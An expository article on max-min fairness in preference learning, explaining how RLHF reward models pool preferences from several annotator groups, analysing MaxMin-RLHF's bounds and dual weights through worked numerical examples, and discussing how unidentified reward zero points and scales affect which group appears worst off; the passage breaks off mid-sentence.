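# Max-min fairness in preference learning across groups: data needs and shared structure

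## Learning one model from the preferences of several groups

Preference learning trains an AI model on human judgements about which of two outputs is better. The standard method for language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in their statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that this approach is practical because choosing the better of two answers usually takes a person far less effort than writing a perfect one.

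Preference learning usually fits a single standard of quality to everyone who compares the model's answers, but people often have different standards. One reader wants a short answer, another wants every step spelled out, and the same model has to serve both. One proposal for such cases, max-min fairness, is to train the model so that the group it serves worst is served as well as possible.

### The three training steps

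*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version of RLHF that most later work follows. The researchers used it to turn OpenAI's large language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors supplied the human judgements.

The first step is supervised fine-tuning. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the model learned to imitate them, on about 13,000 prompts. In the second step, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons. Another network, the reward model, was trained on these comparisons to give each response to a prompt a score, with higher scores for the responses the contractors preferred. The third step is reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model answers prompts,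 the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization shifts the model towards answers that score well. The 31,000 prompts in this step had no human labels, so the model learns about people's wishes only through the reward model and also picks up the reward model's mistakes.

Papers on the subject call the language model a policy and write it as π(y | x), the probability of giving response y to prompt x. The fine-tuned model from the first step is the reference policy, π_ref.

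### From comparisons to a reward

To learn a reward from choices, one needs an assumption about how rewards produce choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the chance of preferring response y to response y′ a function of their reward difference:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here r(x, y) is the reward, which nobody observes directly, and σ is the logistic function. When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward difference of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a difference of 2 gives it an 88% chance. The reward difference is the logarithm of the odds that the better response is preferred.

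Developers then fit the reward model by maximum likelihood, which means that they look for the reward function under which the recorded choices were most probable. With N comparisons, and with y_i^w and y_i^l for the winner and the loser of comparison i, they minimise

$$L(r) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_i^w) - r(x_i, y_i^l)\big)$$

Suppose a long answer wins 73 of 100 comparisons with the same short answer. The fitted reward difference is log(73/27), about 0.99. With only ten comparisons, a few wins more or less change the estimate a lot. Seven wins give 0.85, nine give 2.2, and ten give no finite value.

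Comparisons between responses only give information about differences in reward. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change any predicted choice. Ouyang and colleagues chose this arbitrary constant by shifting the reward model so that the contractors' demonstrations had an average reward of zero.

### From a reward to a policy

The obvious next move would be to train the policy for the highest possible reward. In practice that goes wrong, because the reward model is accurate only for text that resembles its training data, and a policy that strays far enough will find text that scores well and reads badly. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from the reference policy. The objective is

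$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies match and grows as they become more different. The coefficient β > 0 is the penalty per unit of divergence.

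This problem has an explicit solution, on which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, built their method:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The proof is short. For a single prompt x, the penalised reward of any policy π equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is zero exactly when π = π*.

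Suppose a prompt has two possible responses. The reference policy gives the long answer with probability 0.8 and the short one with probability 0.2, and the rewards are 0 for long and 1 for short. With β = 1, the long answer gets weight 0.8 · e⁰ = 0.8 and the short one 0.2 · e¹ = 0.544. Dividing by their sum, 1.344, gives probabilities of 0.595 and 0.405. The short answer is now about twice as likely as before, but the long one is still more likely. The penalised reward rises from 0.2 under the reference policy to log 1.344 = 0.295. With β = 0.5, the short answer's weight is 0.2 · e² = 1.478 and its probability is 0.649.

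Adding a constant to both rewards would multiply both weights by the same factor, which cancels in the division. Rafailov and colleagues prove more generally that two reward functions imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy if their difference depends only on the prompt. The constant can't be recovered from comparisons, but this does no harm as long as there is only one reward function.

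For real text, Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. Even estimating it takes a great deal of computation, so the third step normally relies on reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues avoid this problem by solving the formula for r and fitting the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

### When the comparisons come from several groups

Ouyang and colleagues reported that their contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. That figure alone doesn't show whether the disagreements were noise around a common standard or real differences in what people wanted. The researchers split the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy fell only from 72.4% on the training groups to 69.6% on the held-out group. This suggests that the contractors' preferences had much in common,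 but it is weak evidence about other people, since the contractors were hired partly for agreeing with the researchers' own labels. The researchers also acknowledge that the average labeller's preference may be the wrong target when a text mainly affects a minority.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) show in *MaxMin-RLHF* that when groups differ, maximum likelihood fits a single reward model to the average of their choice probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the feedback. Suppose 900 of 1,000 comparisons between a long and a short answer come from people who pick the long one 80% of the time, and the other 100 from people who pick it 10% of the time. The long answer wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 73% of the comparisons, so the fitted reward difference is again 0.99 in its favour, as if one fairly like-minded population had produced the data. Fitted separately, the difference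 would be 1.39 for the large group and −2.20 for the small one. Training on the pooled reward with β = 1 cuts the probability of the short answer from 0.2 under the reference policy to about 0.08, which leaves the small group worse off than before preference training. The small group's own comparisons helped it only slightly, since the probability would have fallen to about 0.06 without them.

(The average is exact for one pair of responses. Over many responses a mixture of Bradley-Terry models is not in general a Bradley-Terry model itself, and the pooled fit can only approximate it.)

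*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes training losses as implicit rules for combining people's preferences. Ordinary reward fitting weights each group by its share of the data, so the small group in this example loses even though no one decided that it should.

An alternative is to model each group's preferences separately. Let there be U groups, numbered u = 1, ..., U, where a group is a set of annotators assumed to share one reward function r_u. The dataset holds N comparisons, of which N_u come from group u. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) assume that the developer knows each annotator's group, whereas Chakraborty and colleagues estimate the groups from the comparisons.

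Most of the theory adds one more assumption, that rewards are linear:

$$r_u(x,y) = \langle \phi(x,y), \theta_u \rangle$$

The feature vector φ(x, y) is a list of d numbers that describes the prompt x and the response y, and all groups share it. The only part left to learn is θ_u, a vector of the same length that holds the weights group u gives those features.

The assumption has a basis in how reward models are built. A reward model is typically a pre-trained language model with its output layer replaced by a single scoring unit, which computes a weighted sum of the features from the layers below. If those layers are frozen, they supply φ, and only the last layer, θ_u, remains to be fitted. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) set up their analysis this way in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, and Mukherjee and colleagues follow them. Fitting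 θ_u is then logistic regression on the feature differences φ(x, y^w) − φ(x, y^l), a convex problem with known methods for bounding the estimation error. The dimension d depends on the network. Liu and colleagues list 768 for the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 8,192 for LLaMA 70B.

Actual reward models often depart from the assumption. Zhu and colleagues note that InstructGPT's reward training could also adjust φ, but they hold φ fixed to simplify the analysis. A bound on the error in θ_u therefore doesn't include any error in φ. If the fixed features omit something a group cares about, that group's learned reward will omit it too, however many comparisons are collected.

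### Small groups and badly served groups

Discussions of fairness often conflate two ways a group can be disadvantaged. A statistical minority supplies a small share of the comparisons. The worst-off group, which Mukherjee and colleagues call the reward minority, has the lowest expected reward under a given policy, regardless of the group's size.

The smaller group is sometimes also the one that the policy serves worst. Chakraborty and colleagues built a dataset from film reviews in which the majority wanted positive text and the minority wanted concise text. The model they trained on a single pooled reward wrote very positive text and ignored conciseness.

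The worst-off group can be the majority. In the earlier example with two answers, suppose each group has a reward of 1 for the answer it wants and 0 for the other. (This puts the groups' rewards on a common scale, which comparisons alone do not guarantee.) Suppose also that the group with 900 comparisons now wants the short answer and the group with 100 wants the long one. Under the reference policy, the large group has an expected reward of 0.2 and the small group 0.8, because the policy already favors the long answer.

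Which group is worst off can also change during training, because it depends on the policy, whereas a group's size depends only on the dataset. Optimising the policy for the large group's reward with β = 1 changes the figures to 0.405 for the large group and 0.595 for the small one, so the large group is still worst off. With β = 0.5 they become 0.649 and 0.351, and the small group is now worst off.

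A group's size is also distinct from how hard its preferences are to learn. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) presents a method that minimises the worst group's preference loss without a reward model, and tests it on synthetic data. In one set-up, the groups differ in size but see the same kinds of responses. In another, they are equal in size, but the gaps in reward between their responses differ, and smaller gaps make preferences harder to learn. A third combines both differences. The robust method beat a correction that only reweighted the groups by size, most clearly where the groups were uneven, since reweighting does not address the difference in difficulty. The worst group in these tests is the one with the largest loss or reward error, rather than the lowest reward, but here too the number of comparisons would not reliably identify it.

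MaxMin-RLHF, Chakraborty and colleagues' form of max-min training, fits a separate reward for each group and trains one policy for whichever group fares worst. When that group is also a statistical minority, the policy depends on the reward fitted to the least data. In a dataset of 10,000 comparisons, a group with a 1% share supplies 100. If φ comes from the smallest GPT-2, those 100 comparisons constrain at most 100 of the 768 directions in which θ_u can vary, and the group's own data provide no information about the other 668 or more. How many comparisons does the max-min objective need, and does the smallest group determine that number?

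Comparisons from one group may help a model learn another group's preferences. In one experiment by Mukherjee and colleagues, on school arithmetic problems, the simulated majority scores an answer 20% on correctness and 80% on brevity, while the simulated minority scores it 20% on correctness and 80% on step-by-step explanation. Every comparison from the majority therefore holds some information about correctness, which the minority also values. SharedRep-RLHF tries to use this information by assuming that each group's θ_u is a combination of a few common components. How much data this can save depends on how much the groups have in common, which is hard to estimate for a group with only 100 comparisons.

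## The max-min objective and the policy it selects

In MaxMin-RLHF, Chakraborty and colleagues criticize ordinary RLHF by deriving a lower bound on how badly a policy trained on one pooled reward must serve a group with distinctive preferences. They call this an impossibility result and propose the max-min objective as one possible response. The bound and the objective can be judged separately, because a developer could replace the pooled reward with any of several objectives.

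### How far a pooled reward is from a group's own

With three or more responses, a pooled reward can usually only approximate the groups' average choice probabilities. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* with a test on cycles. In three separate comparisons, response 1 might beat 2, 2 beat 3, and 3 beat 1. Under any Bradley-Terry model, this cycle is exactly as probable as its reverse, because each response wins once in both. Two equally large groups whose rewards for the three responses are (1, 2, 3) and (1, 2, 4) each satisfy this condition. But their averaged choice probabilities give 0.0478 for one cycle and 0.0491 for the other, so no single reward function can reproduce the average. More data won't remove this discrepancy, though it is small in this example. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a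 review, describes such mixtures as "notoriously difficult to analyze".

Lemma 1 in the MaxMin-RLHF paper concerns the distance between the pooled reward and a group's own reward. With θ̄ for the weights of the pooled reward, it reads

$$\|\bar\theta - \theta_u\| \;\ge\; \frac{\varepsilon\,(1 - N_u/N)}{4D}$$

D is an upper bound on the length of the feature vectors, and ε measures how distinctive group u's choices are. For a chosen other group j, ε is the total variation distance between the choices of u and j, minus the largest such distance between j and any group other than u. For one pair of responses, total variation distance is the gap between two groups' probabilities of choosing the first response.

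The lemma assumes linear rewards, bounded features, and unlimited data, so the fitted reward has no sampling error. The proof also assumes that the pooled reward exactly reproduces the weighted average of the groups' choice probabilities, which the cycle test shows is not true in general. If the fitted reward does not match this average, it could be closer to group u than the lemma allows.

The last premise is that ε is positive. If three groups are all the same distance from one another, ε is zero for each of them and the lemma gives no bound, although the pooled reward fits none of the three. The group labeled the minority in the proof is chosen by its distance from the others, not by its size, which enters the lemma only through the factor 1 − N_u/N. With two groups, ε is the same for both, so the lemma also covers the larger one.

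The bound is loose in the earlier example of 1,000 comparisons. The large group, with 900 comparisons, picks the long answer 80% of the time and the small group 10%, so ε = 0.7. With a single feature, worth +½ for the long answer and −½ for the short one, D = ½ and θ is the reward difference. By the lemma, the small group's reward is at least 0.7 × 0.9 / 2 = 0.315 from the pooled one, while the true distance is 3.19. Much of the gap comes from the constant. The slope of the logistic function never exceeds ¼ and two feature vectors differ by at most 2D, so D/2 could replace 4D, which raises the bound to 2.52.

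Chakraborty and colleagues thank Rui Yang and Han Zhao for finding a bug in an earlier proof of this lemma. Both names also appear on *MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025), which proves its own lower bound. Its theorem allows any reward function, linear or not, and does not require the pooled reward to match the average. It shows that the loss of a single Bradley-Terry model is at least an entropy term plus 2ρU times the variance across the groups' mean choice probabilities, where ρ is a lower limit on every group's share.

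The theorem computes those means by averaging each group's choice probability over pairs of responses drawn independently from the same policy. This is a problem because every pair is then as likely as its reverse, so the mean is ½ for every group and the variance is zero. Computing the variance for each pair first and then averaging avoids this, and the corrected bound follows from Pinsker's inequality, which relates KL divergence to total variation. For the long and short answers, the corrected bound gives an excess loss of at least 0.049 per comparison, relative to a model that knows which group is choosing. The actual excess is 0.100.

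### The impossibility theorem

Theorem 1 carries the argument from rewards to policies. The alignment gap of group u is the penalised reward that its own best policy would achieve, minus what the policy trained on the pooled reward achieves, with both scored by r_u. The published bound is

$$\text{Gap}_u \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda_{\min}}{64\,\beta^2 L}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon\,(1 - N_u/N)}{D^2}$$

where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the features, and L is the reciprocal of a lower limit on the probability that the policies give any response.

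The exponents in the published theorem don't match its proof. The proof's second-to-last line bounds the gap by a multiple of ‖θ̄ − θ_u‖², and the last line substitutes the bound from Lemma 1. Squaring that bound gives ε²(1 − N_u/N)²/(16D²), but the theorem squares only 4D and leaves ε(1 − N_u/N) unsquared. Since that product is less than 1, the published bound is larger than the proof justifies, by a factor of 1.6 for the small group in the example and 14 for the large one. L should be squared for the same reason. The step from policies back to rewards also drops the normalising constant Z(x).

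None of this threatens the qualitative claim, which has a shorter proof. The previous section's proof of the explicit solution shows that any policy falls short of the best one by β times its KL divergence from it. The gap is therefore exactly

$$\text{Gap}_u = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{pooled}}\,\|\,\pi_u^*)\big]$$

with no need for linear rewards or eigenvalues. It is zero only if the pooled reward happens to produce group u's own best policy. In the two-answer example with β = 1, the gap is 0.82 for the small group and 0.005 for the large one. The printed theorem guarantees the small group a gap of only about 0.002, so it is better to read it as a statement that the gap exists than as an estimate of its size.

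The exact formula also shows that the impossibility applies beyond pooled rewards. If two groups have different best policies, any single policy, including the max-min policy, has a positive gap for at least one of them. The theorem gives a reason not to expect one model to be ideal for everyone, but it doesn't determine how to divide the unavoidable losses.

### The objective

Chakraborty and colleagues divide them by the egalitarian rule of social choice theory, which they take from Amartya Sen. Under this rule, society should make the lowest utility of any of its members as high as possible. With groups in place of individuals, the objective is

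$$\max_{\pi}\;\Big\{\min_{u}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]\Big\}$$

The expression in braces is the max-min value of π. Group sizes do not appear in it, so a group with 1% of the comparisons counts as much as one with 99%. The penalty is the same for all groups, so it does not affect which group is worst off. The minimum comes after the average over prompts, so a group can do badly on some prompts if it does well enough on others.

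In training, the method repeatedly updates the policy for whichever group currently scores lowest.

### Dual weights

The minimum makes the objective awkward to analyse, because the worst-off group can change whenever the policy does. A standard device replaces the choice of a group by a choice of weights. Let λ_1, ..., λ_U be non-negative weights that sum to one. A weighted mean of the groups' rewards can't be lower than the lowest of them, and it equals the lowest when that group has all the weight. So

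$$\min_u \mathbb{E}[r_u] = \min_{\lambda}\sum_u \lambda_u\,\mathbb{E}[r_u]$$

The problem now has a maximum over policies outside and a minimum over weights inside. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, exchange the two with Sion's minimax theorem. The theorem applies because the objective is concave in the policy and linear in the weights, and the set of possible weights is convex and closed. After the exchange, the weights are fixed when the policy is chosen, and the inner problem is ordinary RLHF with the reward Σλ_u r_u. Its solution is the formula from the previous section:

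$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_\lambda(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_u \lambda_u r_u(x,y)\Big)$$

The penalised reward of this policy is β 𝔼_x[log Z_λ(x)]. Minimising this quantity over the weights λ is a convex problem with only U − 1 free variables. The solution gives the dual weights, and the corresponding π_λ is the max-min policy.

Equal values alone don't guarantee that the policy found after exchanging the max and min solves the original problem. The KL penalty provides that guarantee by making the best policy for each set of weights unique. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) contains a similar theorem for a related problem, where the minimum is over possible reward functions instead of groups.

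At the solution, all groups with positive dual weight have the same expected reward, and no other group's is lower. This follows from the derivative of β 𝔼_x[log Z_λ(x)] with respect to λ_u, which is 𝔼[r_u], group u's expected reward under π_λ. Moving a little weight from group v to group u therefore changes the value in proportion to 𝔼[r_u] − 𝔼[r_v]. At the minimum, no such move can lower the value, so if group v has positive weight, 𝔼[r_v] is no higher than any other group's expected reward.

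The max-min policy therefore often leaves no single group worst off. In the earlier case, the large group wants the short answer and the reference policy favours the long one. With β = 0.5, the dual weights are 0.85 for the large group and 0.15 for the small one, both answers get probability 0.5, and both groups have a reward of 0.5. With β = 1, the penalty for moving away from the reference policy is too large for the groups to reach equal rewards, so the large group has all the weight and the max-min policy is the large group's own best policy.

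The dual weights also determine which errors in the learned rewards matter most. If the reward of group u is too high by a small constant, the computed max-min value is too high by λ_u times that constant. A group with zero weight and a clear margin above the lowest can have a rather inaccurate reward without affecting the policy. For a small group with a weight near one, almost all of the reward error carries over to the computed value.

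Wang and colleagues rewrite the solution in terms of the policies that would be best for each group alone. The max-min policy is proportional to the product of those policies, each raised to the power λ_u. If a group has substantial weight, a response that is very unlikely under its policy will therefore also be rare under the combined policy. They use this form to combine models already trained for separate groups, without further reinforcement learning.

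### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, a, b and c, and the reference policy gives each with probability ⅓. Group 1 assigns them rewards of 1, 0 and 0.6, and group 2 assigns 0, 1 and 0.6. Group 1 likes a best, group 2 likes b best, and c is a compromise that both like fairly well. Let β = 0.1.

The groups are mirror images, so the dual weights are ½ each and the weighted rewards for a, b and c are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. Dividing by β and exponentiating gives weights in the ratio 1 : 1 : e. Response c gets probability 2.718/4.718 = 0.576, and a and b get 0.212 each. Each group's expected reward is 0.212 + 0.6 × 0.576 = 0.558.

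If the rewards are weighted 90 to 10 in favour of group 1, the weighted rewards are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.6, and response a gets nearly all the probability. This is close to what pooled training does, though pooling averages choice probabilities, not rewards.

| Policy | a | b | c | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.533 | 0.533 |
| Max-min | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.576 | 0.558 | 0.558 |
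| Rewards weighted 90 to 10 | 0.952 | 0.0003 | 0.047 | 0.981 | 0.029 |

Max-min gives each group only 0.025 more reward than the reference policy does. Its main benefit here is avoiding the collapse in the last row. A smaller β would move its policy closer to always giving c, which has a reward of 0.6 for both groups.

The max-min policy favors the compromise, c, only if both groups value it enough. If both valued c at 0.4, the policy would give a and b 42% of the time each and c only 16%, and each group would expect 0.48. The groups would still do equally well on average, but most individual answers would be highly valued by one group and worthless to the other.

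Because this example is symmetrical, weighting the two groups equally produces the max-min policy. Equal weighting and the max-min objective produce different policies when one group is harder to please than the other.

### The 2024 experiments

Chakraborty and colleagues first tested the method on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, with the film review task described earlier. The majority supplied 80% of the preference data, and a sentiment classifier and a length count were used in place of the annotators. The max-min model produced reviews that were both positive and short. This is an easy case for a compromise because a review can be short and positive at once.

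The second set of experiments used Tulu2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and used GPT-4 to simulate the annotators. In the first of three datasets, group A wanted answers that an elementary school student could easily understand, and group B wanted answers that only a PhD student in the field could follow. The researchers trained single reward models on different ratios of A to B data, then trained policies on those rewards. GPT-4 compared the policies' answers with those of the original Tulu2-7B from each group's point of view.

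| Training | Reward accuracy, A | Reward accuracy, B | Win rate, A | Win rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward, 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Single reward, 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| Single reward, 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| Max-min | – | – | 57.5% | 60.0% |

Most of the minority's loss in accuracy has already occurred at 2:1, where the reward model predicts group B's choices slightly worse than chance. At 10:1 it is right only 42% of the time. The 1:1 row suggests that the two groups were less opposed than their instructions sound. On a pair where they disagree, a single reward model can be right for only one of them. If both groups judged the same pairs, they must have agreed on at least 37% of them for the average accuracy to reach 0.686.

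One of the other two datasets contrasts concise answers with very informative ones, and the other contrasts friendly answers with unfriendly ones. Both show the same pattern at 10:1, where the minority's win rates are 46.0% and 45.0%. For these groups, GPT-4 preferred the model as it was before preference training. The max-min win rates are between 54.5% and 57.8% for all four groups, and the majorities' win rates fall little or not at all.

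These figures are weaker evidence for max-min than they first appear. The evaluation used 50 prompts, so if GPT-4 judged each prompt once, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The training users for the max-min rewards are also described as evenly divided between the two groups, while most of the single-reward baselines had skewed data. The 1:1 baseline is therefore the like-for-like comparison, and max-min is ahead of it for all six groups, by 8 points for the PhD-level group and by 0.8 to 2.9 points for the other five. This advantage is consistent but mostly small. Because the groups had equal amounts of data, the win rates don't test how well the method learns a small group's reward from few comparisons.

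### The egalitarian case and its main objection

*What is the general Welfare?* (2025) traces the argument for protecting the worst-off to a thought experiment that the economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls both used, in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing what place they will have in it. Harsanyi concluded in 1955 that they would maximise average utility, whereas Rawls concluded in 1971 that they would maximise the welfare of the worst-off person, which guards against extreme deprivation.

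Maximizing a sum or average doesn't guarantee protection for the worst-off group. In the standard example, given in *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026), total welfare is the same whether half the people have welfare 1 and half have 0, or everyone has 0.5. Pareto efficiency, which requires that nobody could gain without someone else losing, doesn't guarantee that protection either. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) points out that it can preserve a majority's advantage just because helping the minority would make the majority slightly worse off.

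However, maximising people's average reward is a milder remedy than max-min for some of the unfairness of ordinary RLHF. Shirali and colleagues argue for this objective, and consider a population in which 90% slightly prefer one response, at 1 against 0.5, while the other 10% find it offensive and give it −10 against 0.5. The offensive response wins about 56% of comparisons, but its average reward is −0.1, well below the alternative's 0.5. Averaging rewards therefore protects a minority that cares much more than the majority. The distinctive case for max-min arises in situations like the three responses above, where both groups care equally and one is larger.

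The main objection to max-min is that it allows any loss to everyone else for the smallest gain to the worst-off group. For example, responses d and e might give rewards of 1 and 0.2 for group 1, and 0.10 and 0.15 for group 2. With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, weighting the groups equally gives expected rewards of 0.98 for group 1 and 0.10 for group 2, while max-min gives 0.50 and 0.13. Group 1 loses 16 times as much as group 2 gains, and max-min would select the same policy even if group 1 contained 99% of the users.

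A developer can respond by guaranteeing every group a minimum and then maximising total welfare subject to that floor. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes several such floors. One keeps everyone at least as well off as under a random model. Another uses the max-min value as the floor and selects a Pareto-efficient option from those that reach it. This second version removes waste when several options tie, but it doesn't address the 16-to-1 exchange. With a KL penalty in the objective, the max-min policy is unique, so there are no ties to break. A lower floor does address the objection. Ignoring the penalty, if group 2 were guaranteed 0.11 in the example, the model could give response d 80% of the time and group 1 would have 0.84.

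Another response is to use a less extreme objective. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), a paper on whose feedback to collect, uses a family of welfare functions controlled by an exponent. It proves that a sufficiently negative exponent makes the max-min allocation the only optimum, whatever positive weights the designer chooses. Max-min is thus one end of a range, and Nash welfare, the product of the groups' rewards, is less extreme. Nash welfare favours d over e (0.1 against 0.03), and in the earlier example it selects the compromise c (0.36 against zero for a or b alone). Together, these seem the more reasonable choices.

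The choice of objective is partly a moral one. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) treats population weighting, equal weighting, consensus and max-min as expressing different normative priorities, and a survey by Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, notes that the behaviour of welfare-based methods depends strongly on the welfare function chosen. How the groups are drawn also matters. A minimum over individuals can depend on a single unhappy person. Averaging within groups prevents this, but it also hides people who fare badly inside a group that does well. A developer who splits off a small, dissatisfied subgroup may change the whole policy.

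In the 16-to-1 example, group 2 receives all the dual weight because its reward is lower than group 1's for both responses. Wang and colleagues warn about this case, in which the policy depends largely on one reward and neglects the others, and they put all rewards on a shared scale before taking the minimum. Group 1's large sacrifice makes sense only if group 2 really is worse off, but group 2's low rewards could instead result from an arbitrary zero point in the fitted reward.

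## What comparisons reveal about who is worst off

To train for the worst-off group, a developer has to know which group has the lowest expected reward. Comparisons alone can't identify that group, because they leave an unknown constant in each group's rewards for each prompt. These constants don't matter with a single reward function, but with several groups they can change which one has the lowest expected reward.

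### The zero point

In the earlier example with three responses, group 1 has rewards of 1, 0 and 0.6 for a, b and c, and group 2 has 0, 1 and 0.6. With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, the max-min policy favours the compromise c, and each group's expected reward is 0.56. Adding 0.5 to all of group 2's rewards makes them 0.5, 1.5 and 1.1 but doesn't change its choice probabilities, so it still picks b over a 73% of the time. However, group 2 now looks 0.5 better off, so the max-min policy moves towards group 1. The two groups' expected learned rewards are equal when a's probability exceeds b's by 0.5, and the policy gives a, b and c probabilities of 0.543, 0.043 and 0.414. On the original scale, the expected reward is now 0.79 for group 1 and only 0.29 for group 2. Adding 1 instead of 0.5 would give group 1 all the dual weight and reduce group 2's expected reward on the original scale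 to 0.01.

Since the minimum is taken after averaging over prompts, only each group's average constant matters, and only relative to the other groups. With two groups, that leaves a single number, the difference between the two constants, but varying it can produce any balance between the groups. For any dual weights λ and corresponding policy π_λ, subtracting from each group's reward its expected value under π_λ gives every group an expected reward of zero under that policy. This meets the condition for a max-min solution, so π_λ is the max-min policy for the shifted rewards, which fit the data exactly as well as the original ones. Without a further assumption about levels, the developer can learn from comparisons only that the max-min policy maximises some weighted mean of the groups' rewards.

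A linear reward ⟨φ(x, y), θ_u⟩ has no constant term, but the choice of features still sets its zero point. The earlier groups pick a long answer over a short one 80% and 10% of the time, so their θs are 1.39 and −2.20. With β = 1 and a reference policy that gives the long answer 80% of the time, the max-min policy gives the long answer 31% of the time if the single feature is 1 for long and 0 for short, 50% if the values are ½ and −½, and 94% if they are 0 and −1. Both θs and all the choice probabilities are the same in the three cases.

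Shirali and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They ask which rules for combining the groups' rewards for a response into one score lead to the same outcome under every reward function consistent with the data. Only affine rules, which take a weighted sum of the rewards plus a constant, do so, which excludes max-min and Nash welfare. The proposition is slightly too strong as a claim about rankings, because the exponential of the average reward also ranks responses the same way whatever the constants. The proof does work for the KL-penalised policy, which depends on the size of the score differences as well as the ranking. The proposition covers rules that combine rewards response by response, whereas MaxMin-RLHF takes the minimum of the groups' average rewards, but the example with a, b and c shows that the constants matter there too.

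Chakraborty and colleagues take their egalitarian rule from Amartya Sen, whose framework sets out what information about people such rules require. Maximin requires levels of welfare to be comparable between people, because it depends on who is worst off. Maximising a sum only requires gains and losses to be comparable, because adding a constant to one person's welfare raises the sum equally for every option and so cannot change which option is best. The published MaxMin-RLHF objective has no step that makes the groups' levels comparable.

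### The scale

Gains and losses are not fully comparable either. Suppose group u's real stakes are v_u, and its members choose with some inconsistency τ_u, so that

$$P_u(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{v_u(x,y) - v_u(x,y')}{\tau_u}\right)$$

The fitted reward is then v_u/τ_u, up to the constant. A group's fitted rewards differ widely if it cares a lot or if it answers consistently, and we cannot tell which from its comparisons. The standard Bradley-Terry model hides this ambiguity by setting τ_u to 1 for every group. The probit model, which uses normally distributed noise, has the same ambiguity. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) points out that choices in that model determine rewards only up to a shift and a positive scale factor.

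People may even answer inconsistently because they care a great deal. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, give the example of someone who must choose whether a runaway trolley spares their mother or 1,000 strangers. If this person is torn and would answer either way about equally often, the fitted reward difference is close to zero, as it would be for a choice between sparing an old sandwich and a plastic bag. Their simulations suggest that letting people report indecision can considerably reduce the number of questions needed to learn their preferences.

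Scale affects the policy. In the original three-response example, suppose that group 2 answers twice as consistently as group 1, with the stakes unchanged. Its fitted rewards double to 0, 2 and 1.2. The max-min policy now gives group 1 an expected 0.74 and group 2 only 0.37 on the original scale, so group 2 is worse off for answering more consistently. Averaging the rewards, which Shirali and colleagues favour, removes the constants but is also sensitive to scale. It would give 0.17 to group 1 and 0.89 to group 2.

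### What to compare instead

Shirali and colleagues note in a footnote that their proposition does not cover Borda count. Borda count scores a response by how often people prefer it to the alternatives, so the score also depends on the rewards of those alternatives. Max-min can fall outside the proposition in the same way if the developer replaces each group's reward with a quantity in which the constant cancels.

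One such quantity is the gain over the reference policy, the group's expected reward minus what it would get from π_ref. Another is regret, the shortfall from what the group would get from its own best policy. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, minimise the largest regret, and calculate it without a reward model by using the group's own policy π*_u in its place:

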